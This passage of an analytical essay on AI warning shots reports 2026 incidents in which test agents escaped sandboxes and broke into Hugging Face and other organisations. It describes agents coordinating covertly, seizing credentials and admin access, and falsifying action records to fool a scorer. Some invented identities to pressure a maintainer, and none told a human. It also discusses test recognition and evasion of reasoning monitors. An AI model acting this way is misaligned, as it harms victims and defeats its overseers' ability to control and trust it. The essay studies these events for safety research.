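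Persuading people is harder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how to set up controlled scenarios that would serve as convincing warning shots. It also mentions model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it. A sceptic can object that the researchers created the behaviour themselves.

A company could instead pay a system to admit that it is misaligned. Redwood Research proposes giving money to a foundation that represents the system's interests, in return for help such as showing how the system is misaligned. This should appeal most to early systems with less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, since they have few better options. The company could hold back most of the money until it had better tools for checking that the system had kept its side of the deal. A harmless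 system might claim to be dangerous, so Redwood Research suggests paying only if the system really had schemed.

Bribes and fake replacements may not work well together. A system will accept a deal only if it believes the company will pay, and Redwood Research warns that AI systems may trust people less if they know people try to teach them false facts. If a company regularly invents threats to test its models, an honest offer could look like another test.

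People can also cause incidents by misusing AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that at least some people will deliberately misalign advanced AI, as the creators of ChaosGPT did shortly after GPT-4 launched, when they gave an AI agent the goal of destroying humanity. Ordinary criminals will probably cause incidents more often, because many more people want to steal money than to destroy humanity, and theft requires a much less capable system.

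Misuse is the most dependable source of frightening events at any speed of growth, but also the most likely to teach people the wrong lesson. Catching the criminal and restricting access to the model would not address the danger from a system with harmful goals of its own inside the company that built it. Misuse could even leave people less able to respond. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that a severe pandemic caused with AI's help could keep society busy dealing with the harm while hardly slowing AI development.

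### What a jump would remove

Suppose capability jumped in one step from harmless systems to ones that could defeat everyone who resisted them. If a thousand copies were then running, every one of them could win. None would be weak enough in any ability to be exposed by it, and even the most overconfident would probably be right about its chances. A system that acted early because it feared replacement would succeed.

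Misuse of models from before the jump could still frighten people, and researchers could still provoke those models into misbehaving. But neither would reveal much about the goals of a system so different from those models. Testing the new system would be risky because it might escape.

A jump in only one ability could make warnings more likely. A system that suddenly became superb at hacking but remained a poor judge of its chances would be more likely to do something alarming and get caught. To remove warnings, a jump has to provide everything a takeover requires that the system still lacked. That takes more than a sudden rise in a test score, or even in general intelligence.

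### Having time to use a warning

More incidents can make a warning almost certain without making it early. In the example with three doublings in three months, a tenfold increase in failures leaves people an average of 2.2 months after the first failure. A hundredfold increase leaves 2.9 months, and no increase can leave more than three. People would have longer only if growth were slower or failures began at a lower level of capability.

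People can sometimes react quickly to a shock, though not always by becoming more cautious. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. The launch was a very effective warning, and it started a race. Less than a year later, the United States Congress passed a law that put billions of dollars into education. By 1959 the annual budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds American research, was triple its level before the launch.

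*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses game theory to explain why a warning about AI might fail to slow development. In its model, two competitors choose whether to lead or follow in a race to build AGI, and a disaster harms both equally, whoever causes it. A warning shot may convince them that a disaster would be worse than they thought, but this makes leading and following less attractive by the same amount, so they still choose to race. If each trusts itself more than its rival, the warning makes them race faster, because each becomes more anxious to build AGI first.

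In the model, a warning shot helps only if it is severe enough to change what the competitors stand to gain or lose, for instance by prompting regulators to make developers liable for harm. But this pessimistic result depends on assuming that the winner takes nearly everything. Competitors that expected to share the benefits of AGI would have less reason to race, and might then slow down after a warning.

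## The agent incidents of 2026 and how fast capability was growing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several other incidents came to light over the next two months. These incidents help test the views in this debate because they were real failures that happened while several organisations were measuring how fast AI was improving.

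### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure their full capabilities.

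Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of them, or 22%. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents later discussed with each other, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one. Agents that couldn't succeed in the intended way but still had plenty of time kept looking for another way to score. All the agents downloaded software from the same internal service, and some discovered that they could use it to leave messages for each other.

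Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board. These agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

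Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate their flags, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. So they started looking for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped Hugging Face might hold information about how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. The next day, agents began running their own commands on the company's servers. In less than 13 hours, they had administrator access to parts of its systems. They also copied four private collections of its code.

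This effort was unnecessary. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were worried about, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

The attack lost momentum partly through luck. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same time, including all 11 that the investigators' analysis identified as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

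On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were probably dealing with the same incident. OpenAI told the public a day later. It had discovered what its agents had done nine days after the intrusion began, and might have taken much longer if agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems.

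None of the agents told a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions and found only between three and six agents that had considered it.

### Twelve weeks of smaller failures

The attack looked sudden from outside, but agents had been misusing the same internal service since the spring. OpenAI's investigators later reconstructed the sequence:

- **20 April:** An agent wrote a file to the service for the first time.
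- **8 May:** An agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet through the service and failed.
- **12 May:** An agent left a note asking others for a file it needed.
- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet through the service. At about this time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, as well as some forbidden internet access.
- **26 June:** Agents gained administrator control of the service.
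- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
- **4 July:** The agents' activity overloaded the service. Staff discovered the next day that agents had taken control of it, and they replaced it with a new copy.
- **7 July:** Cyber tests resumed. A day later, agents had found new ways to send messages and reach the internet.

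This is close to what the case for gradual growth predicts. Early attempts were clumsy, later ones did more damage, and staff noticed some of them well before the attack. The internal team's observation in late May came about six and a half weeks before the first intrusion at Hugging Face.

The warnings didn't prevent the attack. When the tests resumed, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but the agents still had impossible tasks and were inclined to look for ways around them. Carlsmith had warned about fixes like this, which remove the visible fault and leave its cause in place. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

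The tendency to cheat had also grown gradually. OpenAI later reviewed the training of the model most responsible for the attack and found that cheating and unauthorised probing had both become more common as training went on. Agents had also begun to exchange more serious information without permission. Training sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, gained access to the hidden original and copied it. It was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI could have measured these trends before July, but it found them only in the later review.

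Gradual growth therefore produced early signs of trouble, but only some of OpenAI's staff saw them. In Shah's view, these signs could have been warning shots if they had persuaded experts, but Hubinger would not count them.

### Incidents that came to light later

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. There were three separate incidents, each involving a different model.

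Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but this did not make it stop. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

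The research model was the newest of the three, so Anthropic sees some reason to hope that more advanced models behave better in this situation. It admits that three incidents are too few to be confident, particularly because the models faced different circumstances. Even if the pattern is real, newer models might care more about avoiding harm, or they might only be better at recognising what their developers would object to.

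The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered its own incident while it was still happening. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model also involved in the Hugging Face attack, took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

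In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems and stopped the tests within about an hour.

AISI found trouble in 8% of its runs, compared with about 0.004% of Anthropic's. The difference probably comes more from the tests than from the models. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, while most of the agents in Anthropic's review had probably never found a way to reach it. Errors in AISI's instructions also made some agents believe they could succeed only by going beyond the task.

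Another group of OpenAI agents had been using a German wiki for programmers as a message board. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), they posted 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks, sharing test answers and ways to get around their restrictions. Some agents may have used several names, so there could have been fewer than 3,700 agents. The technology site tbreak reports that activity fell after someone or something using OpenAI's internet addresses visited the wiki on 21 June, though a few edits continued into early July.

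OpenAI acknowledged this only in early September. Paganini (2026), in *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure*, says that a Reuters investigation forced the acknowledgement, and quotes Reuters as saying that company officials had known for weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, also reports that the company kept quiet for weeks. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI explained that it had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident but the wiki incident as an example of misalignment, similar to behaviour it had already disclosed. OpenAI added that the industry has no clear standard for reporting unexpected AI behaviour.

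This distinction is unhelpful to anyone waiting for a warning shot. A warning shot is supposed to reveal misalignment, but OpenAI was quicker to disclose an incident when it looked like an ordinary break-in.

A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites. Outside researchers had again found more than the company had announced. Cases involving the software package registry RubyGems and an Australian Medicare portal also became public only later.

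| Incident | When it happened | When the organisation running the agents noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins by Claude models | April onwards | 24 July | 30 July |
| Messages on the German wiki | Six weeks, with less activity after 21 June | Some weeks before early September | Early September |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
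| AISI's test runs | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 26 August |

AISI noticed quickly because its security team was watching for the anonymity network that the agent used. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest case, and found it only because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted a search. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing. Similar failures could easily have happened at developers that never looked.

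### How gradual growth was

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into one measure of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, an increase of about 16 points a year. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, puts the trend since April 2024 at about 15 points a year. Epoch's September 2026 estimate is 14 points a year since September 2024.

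At either of those rates, the score would have risen from 150 to 165 or 166 by the time Astra appeared. Astra was therefore less than two months ahead of the trend, which is hardly a discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure. The rate of growth did almost double in 2024, from about eight points a year, but that was an acceleration rather than a jump in the score.

The index has no public score for the unreleased model that ran about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI describes this model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and says it was trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and one of them reproduced an important part of the attack. This makes it unlikely that a sudden leap in general ability was responsible. A leap in persistence or teamwork is harder to rule out, since a general index might not show it.

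Time horizons show a similar pattern. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 214 minutes. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. That is 1.75 doublings in six months, or one every three and a half months. METR's January figures gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months between 2019 and 2025. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

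Later estimates put the doubling time at around four months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says "roughly every four months". At that rate, time horizons become eight times as long in a year, compared with a little over three times at the older rate of seven months.

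METR's tasks are now too short to measure the best models properly. METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, and it considers any estimate above that unreliable. It doesn't consider its June figures robust either. Time horizons therefore can't be used to tell whether capability jumped in the months just before the incidents.

One test does seem to show a jump. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. The three results are comparable because the foundation ran Astra with the same kind of standard software it uses for other models. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with software that used features OpenAI had designed.

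Much of this apparent jump may come from the scale. A score can't go below zero, so a system can improve a great deal before it scores any points. A fairer way to compare progress near the bottom and the middle of the scale is to divide the share of points a system won by the share it missed:

| Date | Score | Points won for each point missed | Growth per month since the previous result |
|---|---|---|---|
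| March 2026 | 0.5% | 0.005 | – |
| July 2026 | 30.2% | 0.43 | About 3 times |
| September 2026 | 62.7% | 1.68 | About 2.7 times |

On this measure, progress was extremely fast but fairly steady. But three results from different companies' models can't establish a trend, and because the test was new in March, nobody knows how quickly scores would have risen before then. AI Impacts' measure depends on that earlier trend, so we can't use it to tell whether this was a jump.

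Cyber ability mattered most in these incidents, and it may have grown faster than general ability. In May, AISI's results on its own cyber tasks were above their previous trend. OpenAI first treated a model as having "High" cyber capability in February, as a precaution. Astra reached "Critical", the next level on OpenAI's scale, in September. But the scale has too few levels to show whether growth was steady or sudden.

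The incidents therefore happened during fast and roughly continuous growth. They provide no direct evidence about whether a large jump would remove warnings, because there was no such jump in general ability. They do show that AI systems can fail visibly even when capability is growing quickly.

Delays in detection do more harm when capability grows fast. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 68% during a three-month delay, compared with 35% if they double every seven months. In the earlier example with three doublings and one visible failure every ten months, people had an average of seven months after the first failure when each doubling took four months. A three-month delay would use up almost half of that time. When each doubling took one month, people had an average of only 1.6 months, so in most cases they would learn of the failure too late.

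### What the agents were trying to do

The agents' reasoning suggests they were reward hacking. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and this was the main motive for about 60. Most of the other 40 or so mainly wanted task solutions or records of what other agents had tried.

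Anthropic found no sign that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own. AISI similarly concluded that its agents acted as they did to complete their task. An agent that is only trying to pass a test fits the exception Kokotajlo had allowed for systems with short-term goals.

The incidents are therefore strong evidence against the idea that AI systems will do nothing alarming until they can take over. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that a system with long-term goals would hide those goals, because in July 2026 such a system would probably have looked like one of the many agents that caused no trouble.

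The attack gives some support to one of Hubinger's premises, that similar systems would find it easy to coordinate. Agents running on the same or closely related models created an organisation within hours. It had leaders, specialist teams and rules for vetoing each other's plans. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in.

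Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information that might help the others, which is strange for a system that optimizes only for its own score. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate when given a tool for it, and thinks they may have carried this behaviour over to the message board. But agents sometimes overwrote each other's work, and one accidentally impersonated another.

Coordination seems to have made early warnings more likely here, although Hubinger expected it to prevent them. The agents' traffic overloaded an internal service on 4 July, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face at once. A single agent might have attracted much less attention. But these agents weren't trying to stay hidden from people for long. If they had shared a reason to stay hidden, they might have used the same skills to do so.

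Carlsmith's definition of power-seeking fits the attack even though the agents weren't trying to take over. They broke out of containment and acquired credentials, computing resources and administrator access, all without permission. About two thirds of the 100 agents expressed interest in getting shared infrastructure or credentials. They wanted this power to get a better score. In many arguments about AI risk, the problem begins this way, because extra access can help a system pursue almost any goal.

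The investigators' findings are limited because the records were so long that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. The same model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also didn't investigate the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Some agents had tried to disguise what they were doing, mainly to fool the scorer. But most were very open about cheating in their reasoning, so it would be surprising if hundreds of them had kept a more ambitious plan out of that reasoning.

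### Were these ordinary security failures?

The agents were mostly trying too hard to do what their owners had asked, although Fortune's description of the incidents as "rogue agent behavior" suggests that they had turned against their owners. One can reasonably blame the companies rather than the agents, because the companies gave powerful systems the job of breaking into computers, removed their usual safeguards and did not secure the test environments properly.

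Anthropic takes roughly this view of its own incidents, which it considers closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had good reason to think the systems it attacked were part of the exercise, at least at first, and it used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. AISI had not told its agents to use the internet only for their task, or to avoid deceiving people.

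The programmer Simon Willison identifies an equally ordinary mistake behind the wiki messages. When it set its restrictions, OpenAI seems to have assumed that an agent couldn't change a website just by requesting a page. Websites are supposed to work that way, but the wiki ran software more than twenty years old that let page requests make changes.

OpenAI's later experiments also support this interpretation. When OpenAI gave its models the software and instructions that customers' versions use, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This suggests that the behaviour may depend more on the setup than on any fixed goal.

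A security failure explains how the agents could get out, but it doesn't explain why they chose to. ExploitGym's instructions made it clear that agents should use only the intended flaw. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few objected to it on ethical grounds. At least one refused to take part. One that carried on wrote in its notes that it did so because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

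AISI's evidence is similar. Its mistaken instructions explain some of the behaviour, but some agents went beyond their task even when they had everything they needed to solve it as intended. Nobody had told the agent to invent false identities. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that its target was real, which is hard to explain entirely by a misunderstanding about internet access.

The way the incidents became public doesn't fit a publicity stunt. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether they were one, meant to show how powerful the companies' models were. But Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI then said nothing about the wiki until journalists reported on it, although a company looking for publicity would have wanted people to know.

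The two explanations are compatible. Better security would have stopped most of these incidents, and better-aligned agents would have stayed within their tasks even in a badly secured environment. The most unusual part is that the agents looked for new ways to break their restrictions, shared them with hundreds of copies and carried on after noting that they shouldn't. Ordinary software doesn't do this, so calling the incidents ordinary security failures is incomplete, although "rogue" exaggerates what the agents wanted.

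For the same reason, the incidents are better warnings about misaligned behaviour than accidents caused by incompetence would be. Bostrom's driverless truck would not have crashed if it had been more capable, but a more capable agent that was given an impossible task and was just as willing to cheat would probably have got further into Hugging Face.

### How serious the incidents were

The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three incidents belong at the second level of Shah's scale, conduct comparable to a crime, since a person who broke into a company's systems in the same way could expect to be prosecuted. AISI's worst case was an attempt at something similar, although AISI has found no evidence of harm. The wiki messages were less serious and fit better with misbehaviour that mainly damages trust in a company.

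None of the incidents comes close to a failed attempt to take over the world, or to Shah's third level, which includes blowing up a building. They are all weak warning shots in Kokotajlo's terms. It is hard to argue that OpenAI's agents were deployed in Hubinger's sense, because most of them ran on a model that the company never intended to release.

Shah gave a 90% probability to a failure at his second level, so he expected events like these. They don't show that he was right about the more serious levels. They also don't settle his argument with Hubinger about deceptive alignment, because these agents wrote openly about cheating.

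One of the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The incidents can't show whether that is true, but the worry is reasonable. These agents were capable enough to break into a well-defended company, which noticed them because they were careless. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, agents may soon be more careful.

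## Whether misbehaviour becomes harder to see as systems improve

Kokotajlo's argument that systems could hide until they can win assumes that they will become good at concealing misbehaviour and judging their chances of success before they can do great harm. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have measured several parts of the ability to conceal misbehaviour. The decisions of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July offer some evidence about how well systems can judge their chances.

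### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness has already made safety tests harder to interpret. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study with OpenAI, examines "scheming", which means covertly pursuing misaligned goals. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to avoid one type of covert behaviour, then tested them on many others. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

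Some of this improvement probably came from the models recognising the tests. After training, o3 wrote that it might be in a test in 4.5% of runs, up from 2.3%, and o4-mini did so in 5.5%, up from 0.9%. Inserting such remarks into a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed the rate of covert actions. But the extra recognition could explain at most about 2 of o3's 12.6 percentage points of improvement, unless o3 often recognised tests without writing it down. For o4-mini, it could explain about half of the improvement.

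Recognition can also rise without any safety training. It rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run that aimed only to improve capabilities, so developers can't avoid the problem just by leaving out safety training.

The rate at which models show awareness of being tested has kept rising. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had its models redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work, while another AI simulated the responses of their tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. In Apollo Research's tests, the rate was 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting, and 50.6% when Astra reasoned for as long as it could. Apollo Research concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in these tests was not substantial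 evidence for or against its alignment.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, also find that models seem to become more aware of their situation as they become more capable. They add that researchers can still study this directly in current models. Doing so depends on models writing down what they suspect. If a future model stopped mentioning tests, its measured awareness would fall even if it recognised every test.

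### Reading a model's reasoning

Nearly everything people know about the July agents' motives comes from their chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out as they work. This evidence is getting worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's release, acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

OpenAI measured this by having a second model read Astra's reasoning and answer questions about what Astra had done. The second model did worse with Astra's reasoning than with Sol's, mainly because Astra writes less, and sometimes almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning, most of the difference disappeared, though not in every test.

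OpenAI also tested how well models can control what they write while reasoning, by giving them harmless instructions such as using only lower-case letters. For reasoning of similar length, GPT-5.5 complied 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. The ratio of successes to failures rose about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 to Sol and eightfold from Sol to Astra. General ability stayed close to its earlier trend over the same period, so this skill, which is useful for concealment, has been improving much faster than models have overall.

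Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. Tests by AISI suggest the time horizon for such work may have grown about tenfold.

Most of OpenAI's evidence that Astra can escape detection comes from tests in which the company told the model to try. In those tests, Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. But it almost never escaped a monitor that saw all of its reasoning and actions and flagged anything suspicious, even if that meant many false alarms. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, so it may be able to hide only misbehaviour that needs little thought.

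These results show what Astra can do when asked to hide, not whether it would try to hide unasked. In a few more worrying cases, Astra learned that it was being monitored and tried to avoid the monitoring without being asked. OpenAI had not seen Sol do this.

A change in how developers build models could make misbehaviour much harder to see. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses "looped Transformers", which pass information through the same parts of the network repeatedly and so can do more work before writing anything. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI is quite confident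 that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but it hasn't found the cause.

If the experts are right, people could lose the ability to see models' reasoning within one or two model generations, even if capability grew smoothly throughout.

### Whether Astra behaves better than Sol

Astra is more capable than Sol and better at hiding misbehaviour, so if the hiding argument is right, testers should see Astra misbehave less. OpenAI saw this in most of the tests it published, but AISI saw Astra misbehave more than Sol.

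| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attacked a planted service outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: tried to get around a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI: followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| OpenAI: serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Apollo Research: falsified data labels | 36% | 0.17% |

The first test resembles the situation that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave the models some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed a second flag in a nearby service that the models had no permission to attack. Sol often attacked the service, but Astra never did, even though it solved only 1.3% of the tasks properly. OpenAI had not trained Astra on this situation, though it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

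AISI simulated difficult cybersecurity tests in which somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In late September, it reported that Astra attacked outside software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These simulated attacks caused no real harm. Some of Astra's actions, such as inventing identities to deceive developers, resembled the real attack on a software project during AISI's own tests in July.

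Astra went outside its task much less often when its instructions were clearer. In earlier AISI tests that OpenAI included in the system card, it did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled this out more explicitly. However, in a group of runs that were especially likely to produce attacks, Astra always considered what the task allowed and often went ahead anyway, so being unaware of the limits doesn't fully explain its behaviour.

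Evaluation awareness could help explain both sets of results. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested has a reason to behave well, while a model that thinks its victims are simulated may see no harm in attacking them. Astra often suspected, correctly, that AISI's environment was a simulation. If it attacks only when such suspicions are correct, the danger to real companies is lower than AISI's figures suggest. But models from another developer have wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before attacking them, so this mistake can do real damage.

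Astra's better results in OpenAI's coding simulation are hard to explain by hidden misbehaviour alone. OpenAI found 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol, judging them by reading the models' reasoning. If it caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, it would have to have missed 58% of Astra's for the two models to have misbehaved equally often. That seems unlikely for acts such as deleting data or turning off monitoring, which leave traces outside the reasoning. Astra also had 57% fewer serious cases when OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model mentioned a test.

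In Apollo Research's test, Astra falsified labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs, but when the researchers followed up, it sometimes repeated the falsehood to a human or failed to correct it. So Astra probably behaves better than Sol in many situations, but it can still mislead people about its failures.

Slightly older models show no clear decline in visible cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports another set of AISI cybersecurity tests, in which GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. With about 475 runs per model, differences this small could easily be due to chance. If these models were getting better at hiding their cheating, visible cheating had not yet become noticeably rarer as a result.

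### What the July agents hid, and from whom

The July agents put a lot of effort into hiding what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their own actions, or about 50% under a looser definition. Agents successfully made false entries in at least 96 records, or roughly 7%. The investigators found only small experiments that were easy to spot, but they may have missed more sophisticated changes.

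In the cases the investigators saw, the agents tampered with records to fool the scorer, but never said they did it to deceive people. They also didn't tamper with their written reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why. One possibility is that OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise models for what they write in their reasoning, so the agents had learned to disregard who might read it.

Some agents did deceive people as part of the attack. One used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, and gave it a harmless-sounding description. This is ordinary deception by an intruder, and it didn't require the agent to hide anything from OpenAI.

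The attack therefore shows that agents will conceal their actions when they think an overseer could lower their score, but not that they were already trying to keep secrets from their developers. Still, people later had to read the same records the agents had tampered with, so a habit learned for fooling a scorer can also weaken human oversight.

### How well the agents judged their chances

A system that is good at hiding its misbehaviour can still expose itself by acting too soon. Researchers can measure how well a model judges its chance of success by asking for an estimate before each task and comparing the estimates with the results. Suppose a model waits to misbehave until it thinks it has a 90% chance of success, but succeeds in only 60% of such cases. Four in ten first attempts would fail, and some of those failures would warn people.

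Nobody asked the July agents for such estimates, but many of their decisions depended on judging what would work. They spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had never set up. Some believed that Hugging Face might be hosting the programs they had to attack, though Wijk and colleagues could identify no good reason for this belief. When some of the agents' environments began restarting unexpectedly, one agent predicted the next wave of restarts from very little data and was wrong. Another later persuaded others to hurry because of a wave that didn't come.

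Their judgement was sometimes much better. One agent considered an experiment that might have helped it cheat. It estimated that the experiment had a more than 10% chance, perhaps more than 20%, of ruining its own task and a less than 5% chance of helping. It dropped the idea minutes before submitting its work. A system would need to make this kind of calculation before deciding to wait.

The agents also learned from each other's failures. After one volunteered for an experiment and never came back, others warned the whole group not to repeat it, and they became more cautious. If hundreds of agents can learn from one agent's mistake, the clumsy stage could be shorter than for agents working alone.

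These examples come from one unusual incident, and they involve small gambles that agents could repeat and compare. A system can't learn to judge its chances of taking over by trying several times. The July agents' mistakes are therefore some reason to expect premature attempts, but weak evidence about how a more capable system would judge a much larger gamble.

### What the cooperation and refusals show

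Shah had pointed out that even identical systems can conflict if each wants something for itself, but the July agents rarely wanted anything for themselves. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that took the group's help while avoiding their share of the work, and found only a few explicit trades. One agent promised to join an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, then tried to delay for two hours. It seems to have given in when another agent pressed it to keep its promise.

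Some agents held back. One concluded that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks. In a third case, an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this would be manipulative and asked the other agents for their consent, and the plan was dropped because of ethical objections.

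Nearly all the agents in the attack ran on the same model, so these refusals show that copies of one model can make different decisions in similar circumstances. This is evidence against the simplest version of the homogeneity argument, in which either all copies behave well or all turn on people at the same moment. But too few agents refused to undermine Hubinger's more important claim that similar systems can cooperate easily.

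A refusal helps people only if they find out about it. The agent that stayed out of the attack did not report the others. In about 1,300 records, the investigators found no agent that told a human. If agents decided independently, that result would be consistent with a true reporting rate as high as one in 430. A group ten times as large could then contain about 30 informers, or none.

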